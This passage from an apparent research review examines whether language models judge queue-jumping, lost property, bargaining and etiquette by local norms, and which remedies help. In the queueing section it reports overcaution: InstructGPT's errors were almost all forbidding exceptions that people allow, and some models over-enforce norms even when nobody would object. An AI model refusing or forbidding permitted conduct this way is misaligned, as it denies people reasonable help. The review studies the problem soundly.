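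The experiment would also have to separate language from place. Models would bargain in Korean and in English, in both a Korean and an American marketplace. A model that adapts to the society should bargain more like the Korean pairs when the marketplace is Korean, even if the conversation is in English. A model that reacts only to the language would make the same change whenever the conversation is in Korean, even in Los Angeles. Researchers should also vary the language of the instructions separately and pair a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller.

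Comparing only final prices could mislead. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) put people, language models and automated traders that maximise their gains into the same game, and found that similar total gains can come from very different behaviour. People made strategic concessions out of a sense of fairness, while the language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers. A test of local custom would therefore need to compare opening offers, the size and timing of concessions, the number of rounds and how often each side walks away.

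Some of the human data already exists. Dindaroglu and Ertac recorded each offer in the Izmir market and estimated the sellers' lowest acceptable prices. They asked sellers for these prices and then bought sheep from them at random prices, which gives sellers a reason to answer honestly. Researchers could give models the same minimum prices and have them bargain in Turkish over a sheep of the same size. The records are from 2011 and cover one market, but they would provide the human comparison that both language studies lack.

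Common behaviour can be rude, so a model that matches it may still bargain improperly. People from each society would need to read the negotiations, without knowing which came from models, and mark any move they considered improper. Some scenes should take place where haggling itself may be unwelcome, such as at a pharmacy counter, because a model can be good at making opening offers and still make one where it shouldn't.

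## Do models judge queue-jumping and taking things by local rules?

A queue usually serves people in order of arrival. People can keep that order by standing in a line, by taking numbered tickets or, as in the Spanish pharmacy, by asking who is last. They may also let someone in greater need go first. In Pursuit's *Now we know*, the psychologist Haslam points out that emergency room patients with a small cut don't mind if someone with a broken leg is seen before them. A pediatrician in Haifa, Israel, had a sign on his door asking people to let more urgent cases go ahead. To judge queue-jumping by local rules, a model has to know how people keep the order and when they make exceptions.

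### Who objects to a queue-jumper?

In the 1980s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram and his colleagues pushed into 129 queues at train stations, betting shops and other places in New York. Jarrett (2008) reports in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers* that people were far more likely to react when the intruder stepped in directly in front of them than several places ahead, although the extra wait was the same. Psychology in Action's *Milgram’s Other Work* adds that people behind the intruder protested more than people in front. Protests also became less common when the researchers planted actors in the queue who let the intrusion pass.

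These experiments measured who protests, but people can also disapprove silently. Someone six places back may be annoyed but leave the complaint to the person directly behind the intruder. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, came closer to measuring disapproval by asking fans waiting overnight for good concert places how they would react to various intrusions. The fans were equally upset whether the intruder pushed in ahead of them or behind them. An intruder behind a fan doesn't set that fan back, so the fans were defending the rule of first come, first served as well as their own places. A model that learned about queues from scenes in which most bystanders stay silent could wrongly infer that they didn't mind.

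### When is cutting in acceptable?

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied when people think it is acceptable to cut in line. They analysed answers from 301 people, who each judged scenarios set at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, from a total of 25. At the deli, one customer has dropped a spoon and needs another, one wants to buy a second soda, and one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar. Participants said whether each person could go ahead without waiting. They also rated how cutting in would affect that person and the others in line, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

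People's approval of cutting in line varied by degrees across scenarios. If they had simply applied the rule "don't cut in line", nearly all of them would have said no every time. Adding an exception for anyone who doesn't want the main service, such as the customer who needs a spoon, did not explain the pattern either.

Participants approved less often when they expected worse effects, and their answers about what would happen if everyone did the same predicted their judgments best. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that people ask themselves "what if everyone did this?" The evidence is a correlation, so people may have disapproved for some other reason and then predicted bad consequences. The rating questions probably didn't create the judgments, though, because asking them first or last made no detectable difference in any scenario.

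### The 2022 test of language models

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, turned this research into a test of language models. They added a fourth setting to the three, a classroom where children line up for a snack, which gave 66 queueing scenarios in total. The human answers came from 403 people, 301 in the earlier study and 102 in two classroom studies.

The scenarios varied how long the person would delay the line, how badly off they would be if they had to wait, and whether cutting in would defeat the purpose of the line. A girl who received a rotten apple, for example, has already waited without getting what she waited for. How much the person needed the service made a large difference. Only 5 percent of participants would let someone skip the airport line when their flight left in three hours, but 88 percent would let the diabetic customer order first.

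The models had to predict whether most people would allow the exception. The test also included 54 scenarios about interfering with a neighbour's property. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which penalise a model for getting only one of the two answers right.

| Method | Queueing | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 44.9 | 57.6 |
| Always answering "no" | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| Delphi++, trained on 1.7 million moral judgments and more | 36.6 | 70.6 |
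| InstructGPT, a successor to GPT-3 | 42.4 | 70.0 |
| InstructGPT with guided questions | 62.1 | 70.7 |

When asked directly, InstructGPT did no better than guessing on queues. Across the whole test, 98.5 percent of its errors were forbidding something that people would allow. In 79 percent of its explanations, it quoted the rule without mentioning what was unusual about the situation. The guided questions helped by having it work through the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before it answered. On property, even the guided version scored about the same as a program that always answers no.

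These models are now obsolete, so their low scores don't show how a current model would do. All 403 human participants lived in the United States, and Jin and colleagues restrict their conclusions to that population. They also describe the rule against cutting in line as socially constructed and specific to a culture. Even a model with a perfect score would have learned only when Americans make exceptions, and could still be wrong about customers in Havana.

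### When a friend waves you forward

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) surveyed 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and compared their answers with those of GPT-5.4-mini and five small open models. In one of the 63 scenarios, a friend in a Brazilian market queue waves someone ahead. The norm supplied with the scenario, taken from NormAd, puts social connection above the order of the queue, but the person waved ahead prefers to keep to the order.

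Between 83 and 100 percent of the people surveyed would keep to the order themselves, but on average the models chose this 0 to 20 percent of the time. Borah and colleagues conclude that the models over-enforce the norm of social connection and that people favour fair procedure.

The survey also asked what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. Among participants judging a queue in their own country, 60 to 80 percent said it would be accepting the friend's offer, although at most 20 percent would accept it themselves. A model's advice to accept may therefore match what people tolerate but not what they would do.

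Neither figure is reliable enough to settle the point. Percentages such as 83 and 20 suggest that only five or six people answered each version. The instructions also told participants which option followed the local expectation, so their answers about what is appropriate may partly repeat the instructions. And the scenario gives little information about the people most affected, the customers behind the friend, who would have to wait longer because of the offer, while the friend would lose nothing by making it.

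The wider survey is a reason not to treat any country's queueing rule as fixed. People agreed less about scenarios set in their own country, where on average about 80 percent chose the more common answer, than about those set elsewhere, where 88 to 91 percent did. This may be because outsiders know the standard rule but not when locals ignore it.

### When is taking something theft?

Most societies condemn theft, but they can disagree about which acts count as theft. Law and custom can also differ on this. For instance, custom may allow someone to keep a coin found on the pavement even where the law requires finders to report it. Neither law nor custom shows how honest people are, meaning whether they follow those rules when nobody is checking.

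This difference matters for testing models. *ALI-Agent* (2024), a system that writes test cases for language models, built one case on a railway's rule that anyone who finds lost property on its premises must hand it to authorised staff at the nearest station. The case tests whether a model can apply that rule, but not whether it can judge what villagers expect of someone who finds an umbrella beside a footpath.

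The best-known cross-cultural evidence on lost property is about how people behave. Research assistants took 17,303 wallets into banks, hotels, post offices and similar places in 355 cities across 40 countries. According to Smithsonian Magazine, each assistant told an employee that they had found the wallet on the street, were in a hurry and needed the employee to take care of it. Norton (2019), in *'Lost Wallet' Test Reveals How Honest People Are*, reports that 40 percent of employees contacted the owner when the wallet held no cash and 51 percent when it held about $13. Employees were more likely to contact the owner of a wallet with money in 38 of the 40 countries. The researchers attribute this partly to people's reluctance to see themselves as thieves.

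Countries differed widely. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, describes Switzerland and Norway as the most honest and China and Morocco as the least. This ranking measures what employees did, and an employee who keeps a wallet may still think it wrong, so the ranking may be a poor check of whether a model knows local norms about lost property.

The ranking also depends on what counts as honest conduct. *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement* (2023) repeated the experiment in China and recorded both whether anyone emailed the owner and whether the wallet could be recovered. According to NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底?* ("Do Chinese people rank last for honesty?"), 27.4 percent of owners received an email, but the team recovered 77.8 percent of the wallets. Many employees evidently kept the wallet safe without emailing the owner.

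Emailing the owner of a lost wallet and keeping the wallet behind the counter are both ways to follow the principle "return lost property to its owner." A model that learned from stories in which an honest finder tracks down the owner might judge a careful Chinese receptionist to be dishonest. It is less clear why Chinese employees behaved this way. The replication researchers linked the behavior to collectivism, but the original team found that this link disappeared once a statistical error was corrected. In *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues also report that the psychology of reporting a lost wallet in China differs somewhat from what the 40-country study suggested.

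### How a rule from a story could go wrong

When a model learns a property rule from one society's stories and applies it in another, it can condemn taking that people there permit or excuse a real theft. The cases below illustrate these errors but are not findings about any model.

Suppose a model has read many tales in which a farmer punishes children for taking apples. A visitor to Sweden asks it whether they may pick wild blueberries in a privately owned forest. Sweden's right of public access allows this, but the model calls it stealing. Suppose another model has learned from stories about a village where everyone gathers fallen branches in the landowner's wood. It treats any wood in a forest as free to take, and does not object when a man fells a tree there and sells the timber. The villagers would call him a thief, because their custom covers only fallen wood.

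A young man takes his uncle's bicycle without asking and returns it in the evening. In some families this is normal, and a model that calls it theft could start a quarrel. But a model that has learned "relatives share what they have" may also excuse him if he sells the bicycle. Awad and colleagues mention that taking coffee from a colleague's desk may be fine if the colleague would agree to it. The same principle fits both bicycle cases, since the uncle would agree to the ride but not to the sale. It probably transfers well, but a model still needs local knowledge to predict what an uncle would agree to.

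Anthropologists use the term **demand sharing** for a practice in which people ask outright for a share of what someone has, and refusing is the offence. The Ik hunters who went out alone may have been avoiding such requests. A model trained on stories that treat "it's mine, so I can say no" as reasonable would advise a hunter to decline politely, and his neighbours would call him mean. Conversely, a model that has learned that people should give whatever they are asked for could advise a pensioner to hand over her savings to a persistent caller.

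Famous stories can also reward theft. In "Jack and the Beanstalk", Jack steals a giant's treasures and lives happily ever after. Readers understand that stealing from a giant is an exception, but a system like Quixote would simply learn to take the treasure.

### What tests of models have covered

Researchers have mostly tested models on theft by name. For *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality*, Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson (2024) asked GPT-4 in October 2023 to estimate how justifiable people in 63 countries consider 18 acts, then compared its estimates with survey answers. Across countries, the estimates and answers correlated at 0.90 for homosexuality but only 0.03 for avoiding a fare on public transport. For ten violent or dishonest acts together, including stealing property, the correlation was 0.30 in richer countries and −0.16 in poorer ones.

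GPT-4 seems to have ranked countries from conservative to liberal and used this ranking for every issue. It estimated that liberal countries were less tolerant of violence and dishonesty, but the survey showed no clear link. Armenia and the Philippines differed most in the survey on these acts, yet GPT-4 gave them nearly the same score. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* found that newer models also estimate many everyday norms poorly.

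Even accurate estimates would be of little help with the examples above. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) tests models against the same kind of survey, where the relevant item is "Stealing property". Calling an act stealing already classifies it as wrong, so answers to this item show how strongly people condemn theft, but not whether they would call gathering firewood theft.

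In a more detailed test, *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 42 short ownership disputes and asked 108 people in China and 24 versions of various language models to divide 100 points among the claimants. In one dispute, someone uncovers a piece of amber, but a wave carries it off before they can pick it up, and another person later finds and takes it. Most people gave the later finder all 100 points. The models split into two groups, one giving the later finder about 40 points and the other about 70. Someone who followed the first group's judgment would expect the later finder to hand over the larger share, and most participants would disagree.

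Overall, a model's answers were about as similar to a person's as two people's answers were to each other (0.698 and 0.700 on a scale from 0 to 1). The models' answers were more similar to one another (0.829), which is similar to what Wu and Piper found for the morals of stories. Where people were divided, the models also often gave answers in between. When a couple disputed a shared tent, one group of people gave its original buyer about half the points, another group gave the buyer all of them, and the models gave the buyer 70.

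Models also responded differently from people when the details of a dispute changed. When someone made an object from another person's material, people gave the maker 43 fewer points if the object was a gold necklace than if it was a rabbit woven from grass. The models gave the maker only 21 fewer. In another set of disputes, the models gave a later holder 16 more points when others recognised that holder as the owner, while people gave 4 fewer.

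The human participants were all in China, so these differences can't show whether the models would fit another society better. The disputes are about who owns something, so they don't cover demand sharing, where people may agree on who owns the meat and argue only about whether the owner can keep it.

Some newer tests cover cases where an owner's permission may be unnecessary. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tested models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a collaborator it cannot reach. Half of the cases were hard because breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to apply rules often got the hard cases wrong, while models told to imagine a negotiation between the people affected were right nearly every time.

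However, the researchers decided which answers were right. Their results show that current methods can make a model more flexible than InstructGPT was, but not that owners in any particular society would accept its decisions. None of these studies compares a model's judgment of an act of taking with ratings of the same act from several societies, and only a handful of people rated Borah and colleagues' queue example. There is therefore very little direct evidence on whether models judge queues and property by local rules.

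### A test for both

A suitable test would start from two ordinary scenes and change one feature at a time.

| Feature | A customer asks to go ahead of four people in a pharmacy | A passer-by takes five fallen apples from a neighbour's land |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cost | The request takes five minutes instead of ten seconds | The passer-by fills five sacks |
| Need | The customer's child has a high fever | The passer-by has not eaten all day |
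| Purpose | The customer waited earlier and got the wrong medicine | The passer-by sells the apples |
| Relationship | A friend at the front waves the customer ahead | The passer-by is the neighbour's nephew |
| Local form | People sit and remember whom they follow | The apples are still on the tree |

Another pair of scenes would cover demand sharing, with the passer-by asking for some apples and the neighbour either giving them or refusing. Raters would judge the neighbour's conduct as well as the passer-by's.

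The test should change one feature at a time, because results are hard to interpret when several features change at once. In Xiao and colleagues' disputes, the grass rabbit and the gold necklace differ in material, product and the work involved, so the value of the material may not be the only reason for the different results. The test also needs control versions with an irrelevant change, such as the colour of the passer-by's coat. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used descriptive control pairs alongside its moral ones, since a model's answer might depend on moral content, on any judgment of conduct or only on the word "morally". For the same reason, the questions should ask whether people would object, and avoid words such as "steal" and "cut in".

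In each society, local people would read the scenes in their own language and say whether they would do this themselves, whether most people there would object, and whether it is against the law. Asking these questions separately would help distinguish honesty, custom and law. Nobody should tell the raters which answer is customary. With 100 raters for each version, chance would typically shift the difference between two versions by up to about 7 percentage points, so the study could still detect large effects. Raters should come from both towns and villages, because someone who has never gathered firewood may not know the custom.

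The model would estimate what share of people in each society would approve. Its error in responding to a change, adapted from a measure that Xiao and colleagues use, is

δ = (model's estimate after the change − model's estimate before) − (people's approval after − people's approval before)

A value of 0 means that the model's estimate changes by the same amount as people's approval, even if both of its estimates are too high. As an invented example, suppose that 15 percent of people in each of two societies would let a stranger go ahead, and the only change is that a friend waves the customer forward.

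| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| People who approve after the change | 20% | 70% |
| Change in people's approval | +5 | +55 |
| Change in the model's estimate | +30 | +30 |
| δ | +25 | −25 |

The average error is zero, but the model would be wrong in both societies. It would encourage customers in A to accept an offer that most people there dislike, and it would understate how welcome the offer is in B. Researchers should therefore report δ for each society separately.

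To find out why a model fails, the researchers could present each scene with only the country named, with the true local rule added, and with a false rule in its place, as Arif and colleagues did with their scenarios. A model that fails with the country alone but succeeds with the true rule probably didn't know the rule or didn't retrieve it. One that accepts the false rule may be following whatever it is told. The researchers should also ask the model for advice in its own words and put it in simulated scenes where it has to act, since a model that knows a norm may not follow it.

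People from each society should also contribute their own scenes, because a researcher from elsewhere might never think to ask whether the neighbour is allowed to refuse.

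## Do context, language or further training make models follow local norms?

A model that gives a host in Jakarta bad advice about a gift may not know the local custom, or may know it but not apply it. Developers can name the society, state the local rule, use the local language, give the model time to reason, train it on collections of norms, or provide feedback from the people it interacts with. These remedies address different failures. For example, if the model doesn't know the custom, stating the rule can help but naming Indonesia can't.

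### Naming the society and stating the rule

Arif and colleagues compared the first two remedies on the same 9,261 scenarios. The table shows how often written advice from three open models matched the documented norm, depending on what the prompt added to the situation.

| Added to the situation | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
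| True rule | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| Country and true rule | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false rule | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

Giving models the rule helped more than naming the country, as in NormAd, but doing both worked best. Naming the country still mattered because models given only the rule sometimes kept to their default advice. Outside the English-speaking countries, when a true rule contradicted a model's default advice, the models followed the rule 61 to 67 percent of the time without the country's name and 88 to 92 percent with it. Giving a broad value, such as avoiding offence, helped less than giving the rule. Where such a value applied, adding it to the country's name improved the advice by 8 to 13 percentage points.

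Stating the rule in the prompt helps only if the rule is correct. When the prompt falsely claimed that Indonesians open presents immediately, or made a similar false claim about another country, the models did worse than with no information. They chose the right answer from two options 29 to 44 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance.

A false rule in the prompt often overrode what the models had learned about local norms without erasing it. In cases that Llama had answered correctly when given only the country, it gave the right advice only 26 percent of the time once the prompt included a false rule. When the researchers blocked Llama's access to the text of that rule while it wrote its answer, the figure rose to 89 percent. Gemma's rose from 18 to 86 percent.

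Accuracy depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false rule. Only 5 to 8 percent of answers were right when the prompt credited the rule to a guide to local customs, compared with 31 to 86 percent when it called the rule hearsay and 43 to 91 percent when the user expressed doubt. Many systems look up documents and add passages to the prompt, so a rule from an outdated guidebook would reach the model with the kind of label that made false rules most convincing.

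### Does the local language help?

A user who writes in Turkish hints at which norms apply without naming a country. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, compared this hint with explicit cultural framing, which instructs the model to answer as a person from a given country. They asked ten models 63 survey questions in the languages of 11 countries. The prompts had to ask for a human's answer because the models otherwise switched between answering as a person and answering as an AI that, for example, doesn't need leisure time.

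The figures in the table come from the 2025 preprint of *LLMs and Cultural Values*. They are average correlations across countries between the models' answers and people's. The Hofstede survey scores countries on six cultural dimensions.

| Prompt | Hofstede survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, answer as a human | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, answer as a person from the country | 0.28 | 0.38 |
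| English, answer as a person from the country | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Explicit cultural framing helped more than using the local language, and combining the two worked less well than explicit framing in English. Changing the language altered the answers about as much as changing the named country, but mostly in ways unrelated to how people in those countries differ.

Framing did not remove the models' default either. When the researchers asked in English for an Indian person's answers, the models' overall pattern of answers correlated at 0.20 with that of Indian respondents and at 0.67 with that of Germans.

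Prompting in the local language slightly raised accuracy on everyday norms in the 90-society survey, and Persian prompts sharply improved replies involving taarof. Language may help most when following the norm means using the right words. For moral dilemmas, *One Model, Many Morals* found that the considerations that swayed a model's verdict varied with the language but only partly matched known cultural patterns.

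The language of a prompt is an even weaker hint about local norms in multilingual countries such as Luxembourg, an example from *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025). Luxembourg has three official languages and conducts its legal business in French, so a resident who asks in French about a legal letter reveals little about how their neighbours receive guests.

### Does time to reason help?

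Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps could help a model apply a norm that it has learned but would otherwise overlook. For example, it might take into account that a friend lives in China before it recommends a clock as a gift. The steps can't supply a custom that the model never learned.

The results are mixed. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model reason before answering questions in which a local custom mattered. The share of answers that mentioned a relevant norm rose from 52 to 58 percent on one set of questions and fell from 81 to 77 percent on another.

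Reasoning in the culture's language may work better. *x1* (2026) trained models to choose the language they reason in, and found that they recalled fewer cultural facts than the original models but more of those facts were correct. However, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that a model trained to reason in Japanese, mostly on mathematics, code and logic, scored lower on Japanese commonsense morality than a comparison model. The training may have weakened its social judgment.

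*Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) reports more favourable results. Models inferred a society's norms from survey questions and then applied them. Larger models did better, and a small model improved when it used norms that larger ones had inferred. The paper attributes these results to reasoning ability, but larger models also know more to begin with.

Reasoning models have no clear advantage in a related skill, working out what people think and want. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), they scored higher than similar non-reasoning models on one test and lower in every comparison on another.

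It is also hard to tell from a correct answer whether the model used the norm. *CultureForest* (2026) describes a model that received a norm about the order of greetings, never mentioned it, and still reached the right verdict from general social sense. Relying on general social sense would fail where the local custom is surprising.

### Training on collections of norms

Fine-tuning on norms is meant to help models that don't know the local norms or rely too much on their default. Arif and colleagues trained their three models on sample answers for 67 countries, then tested them on those countries and eight new ones. When the prompt named only the country, the advice improved by 5 to 12 points for the trained countries and by 4 to 8 points for the new ones. The models can't have learned the new countries' customs from examples about other places, so they had probably learned to rely less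 on their default.

The same training made the models more likely to accept false rules. When given a false rule about one of the new countries, they answered correctly 4 to 18 percent of the time, down from 16 to 47 percent. Adding examples that corrected a false rule before answering raised this share to between 86 and 93 percent, but the models then followed true rules 5 to 7 percentage points less often than before any training. A model trained this way could reject someone's accurate description of their own community's customs.

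NORMCRAFT avoids retraining the model that talks to the user. It trains a separate model, the norm generator, to write down the norms that apply to a situation. The process has four steps:

1. Zhang and colleagues took 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, using the scenarios behind Borah and colleagues' study.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the norms into situations in which a person has not yet acted, has followed the norm or has broken it. This produced 1,290 examples.
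3. The generator, a version of Qwen with 9 billion parameters, learned to read a situation and write out the norm behind it.
4. When a user asks a question, the generator writes the relevant norms, and a second model receives both and answers.

In one example, a user asks for advice on sunscreen. When its prompt includes the generated norms, the second model also recommends clothing suited to the place.

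The table shows results on SafeWorld, a set of questions that each come with a reference list of norms. Coverage is the share of answers that contain at least one norm from the list. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims about norms that match the list, averaged across answers. The same 4-billion-parameter model wrote all the answers.

| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 52.4% | 31.7% |
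| Keyword search for norms in the training data | 50.9% | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning the answering model | 58.8% | 39.1% |
| Untrained generator | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% |
| NORMCRAFT | 76.8% | 53.2% |

Most of the gain in coverage did not require training. Having a larger model write the norms first added 20 points, and training it on norms added another 4. Looking up norms in the training data didn't help, which suggests that a collection of norms helps little unless the system can pick the one that applies. The trained generator improved coverage by 14 to 36 points for all 14 answering models that Zhang and colleagues tried, and helped small models most.

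GPT-5.6 Luna, another AI model, produced these scores. Two people then scored 200 of the answers without knowing which method had produced them. They put coverage at 51 percent for answering directly, 73 percent for NORMCRAFT and 75 percent for the untrained generator with three examples. Their scores therefore support writing the norms out first, but not the claim that training the generator works better than a good prompt.

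Zhang and colleagues also checked the generated norms. Before training, software and a reviewing model checked that each example stayed faithful to the original norm and that the situation did not reveal that norm. After training, GPT-5.6 Luna compared the generator's output with reference norms held back from training. The average score rose from 0.66 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained generator reached 0.76 when given three examples. People from the societies concerned did not judge the norms, so a real custom missing from the references would have counted as an error.

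### Learning from the people a model meets

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tests whether models can learn customs from how others react, as people often do. It uses 1,264 simulated conversations set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each, a learner wants something from another character, who agrees only if the learner follows local norms. The other character may turn cold or refuse, but must not explain what went wrong.

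In one scenario, the learner manages an orchard in New Zealand and wants a long-term freight contract from Stacey, a logistics director. Stacey jokes and chats, but expects the learner to be direct, appeal to common sense and stick to what they have agreed. A learner that is vague about costs because Stacey seems relaxed doesn't get the contract.

The learners were six small open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. After each conversation, a judge gave the learner a reputation score of 1 if it had shown every norm on a checklist, 0 if it had missed some and −1 if it had broken any. Liu and colleagues compared three aids:

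- Reasoning: the learner writes one sentence about its goal and the relevant norms before each reply.
- Turn-by-turn memory: at each turn, the learner updates notes on what the other person believes and wants.
- Reflective memory: after the conversation, the learner reviews the transcript and its score, writes down general rules, and receives them again in similar conversations.

| Learner | No aid | Reasoning | Turn-by-turn memory | Reflective memory |
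|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 3B | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Only reflective memory helped every model. It raised Gemma 4 E4B's average score by as much as turning about ten in every hundred conversations from a violation into a complete success would. Reasoning produced a statistically significant gain for only one model, Qwen3 8B. Frequent note-taking may have helped less than reflection because a single remark is weak evidence of a general custom.

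These scores come from repeated attempts at the same scenarios, so a learner could improve by remembering what Stacey in particular had liked. Scenarios the learners had never tried are a better test of transfer. In those, rules learned from earlier conversations raised Gemma 4 E4B's score by 0.12 and Qwen3 8B's by 0.06, though Qwen did not improve in the Saudi scenarios.

In a small extra experiment, Liu and colleagues reversed 15 norms, such as requiring special respect for children instead of seniors. Reflective memory raised Gemma's score from −0.42 to −0.03, though Gemma still broke the invented norms about as often as it followed them. Because the models could not have known these norms beforehand, the gain must have come largely from the feedback.

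Holding the conversations in the local language made less difference. Without memory, it raised the average score in the four countries where this was possible by about 0.04 for Gemma and 0.12 for Qwen. With reflective memory, scores in English and the local languages were almost the same.

The judge was an AI model, Gemma 4 31B, which also played the other character. Two people checked 60 of its verdicts, and both accepted 92 percent of them. The results could still favour the Gemma learners, which belong to the same family as the judge. Local reviewers found 96 percent of a sample of scenarios plausible but only 90 percent free of stereotypes. Most of the problems were in the roles of Japanese women.

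Real people also give less useful feedback than this judge. A host who dislikes a guest's manners may smile and never invite them again, and a company may refuse a contract because of the price. A model that learned from such reactions could easily miss a norm in the first case and infer one that doesn't exist in the second.

### A country's average and the person asking

The main objection to all these remedies is that the person asking may not share the norms of their country. A migrant may follow the customs of two places, a visitor may not want to follow local customs, and a dissenter may reject them. Borah and colleagues studied such conflicts between local norms and personal wishes. In one conflict, a guest at an Ethiopian meal is expected to eat from a shared dish but would be more comfortable with a separate portion.

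Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country can produce caricature. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Llama to answer as a Russian, it sometimes began its replies with "Comrade". Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields.

Naming a country can also affect how much freedom a model allows. Borah and colleagues found that, averaged over their six models, the models allowed more room for personal wishes in Western and Latin American settings than in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. The models were also strictest when both people came from the same country. This makes sense because visitors may get some leeway, but it puts local dissenters at a disadvantage.

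One model, Mistral, nearly always favored following the norm, even when host and guest both preferred to ignore it. If nobody present would object to a separate portion, advice to eat from the shared dish isn't needed to avoid offending anyone.

A model without local information falls back on a default that suits English-speaking countries best, so ignoring the country would not avoid the problem. A migrant in Jakarta would still get advice based on the average of a society they may have no connection with. The better replies to the objection still have the model use the local norm, but as one piece of information among others.

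Zhang and colleagues recommend letting users explain their circumstances, contest a generated norm and decline advice based on it. This works well for personal wishes but less well for the norm itself, since visitors often ask because they don't know what the host expects.

A model can use local cues to work out which norm applies. If a host says "please keep your shoes on", that request overrides whatever is usual in the country. Veselovsky and colleagues found that even one culturally specific word in a prompt was often enough to bring out local knowledge. But a single word indicates the place more than the person, so a model that relies on it can still stereotype.

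A model could state its uncertainty by telling the guest that many hosts would expect them to share the dish, but that some would gladly provide a separate plate. To do this well, it has to know which norms people disagree about. Borah and colleagues compared how much answers to each scenario varied among people and among models, and the best correlation between the two was only 0.24. The models that Arif and colleagues tested expressed doubt in only 5 to 14 percent of the answers they got wrong after reading a false rule.

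Giving models detailed personal information does not reliably bring their answers closer to people's. When Borah and colleagues told the models a participant's country, age and gender, some came closer and others moved further away. None of these studies tested whether users got better advice from a system that asked them first.

### Which remedies have changed behaviour?

The strongest evidence comes from tests in which a model had to write advice or take part in a conversation.

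| Remedy | Evidence from advice or conversation |
|---|---|
| Naming the society | Better written advice, especially outside English-speaking countries |
| Stating the local rule | Large gains in written advice, but large losses if the rule is false |
| Local language | Large gains in taarof replies, smaller ones in the simulated conversations |
| Time to reason | Inconsistent in both written advice and conversations |
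| Training on norms | Better written advice and taarof replies |
| Feedback from the people met | Better conduct in simulated conversations, with an AI judge |

Only multiple-choice surveys support telling a model to answer as a person from a given country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that a simple prompt of this kind could reproduce real cultural differences, but warned against assuming that survey answers predict what models do in other uses. The gap that He and colleagues found between recognising a taboo and respecting it supports that warning.

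## How can mismatched norms be found after deployment?

Before release, developers can test a system only on situations someone thought of. Once it is in use, people ask it about weddings, debts and neighbours that no test covered, so someone has to look for mismatches in real conversations. That person must decide whose norms to compare the conversations with.

### Whose norms count?

Suppose a Canadian student staying with a family in Cairo asks an assistant how to show that she enjoyed dinner, and it tells her to finish everything on her plate. NormAd lists an Egyptian norm that guests should leave a little food, so the advice looks like a mismatch. But the student would see nothing wrong with a clean plate, and this family may dislike waste. Whether the advice counts as a mismatch could therefore depend on whether one asks the user, the people present or a national sample.

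The user is the easiest person to ask, but she is a poor judge of this advice, since she sought it because she didn't know the custom. The family would know whether she had offended them, but they never see the conversation and the developer has no way to reach them. Researchers can survey a national sample in advance to compare countries, but a national average is a poor guide to one household, and relying on it alone risks stereotyping.

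The choice of whose norms to use can depend on whom the behaviour affects. When the assistant advises the student on how to behave towards the family, the family's norms matter most because they could take offence. The student's own norms matter most when the assistant asks about her income. A national sample is a fallback for when nobody knows anything more specific.

What users write can reveal their norms. *CCBENCH* (2026), a test built on health questions, uses background conversations in which a person follows or avoids a norm without naming their culture. Its instructions are to check whether the person's position is clear from the conversation alone. A monitoring team could likewise judge an answer by the norms a user has shown rather than those associated with her nationality.

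If the student wants to finish her food but the family expects her to leave some, the assistant can tell her what they probably expect and let her choose. That answer should not count as a mismatch by either standard, but advice that leads her to offend the family without knowing it should.

People from the same place also disagree. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of models that judge images, points out that differences between human raters may reflect distinct norms rather than error. If 12 of 20 Egyptian raters object to the advice about the plate, a majority vote records a mismatch and leaves out the eight who didn't. Recording that 60 percent objected is better, since a developer might reasonably treat that case differently from one where 95 percent object.

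### When should a system depart from local custom?

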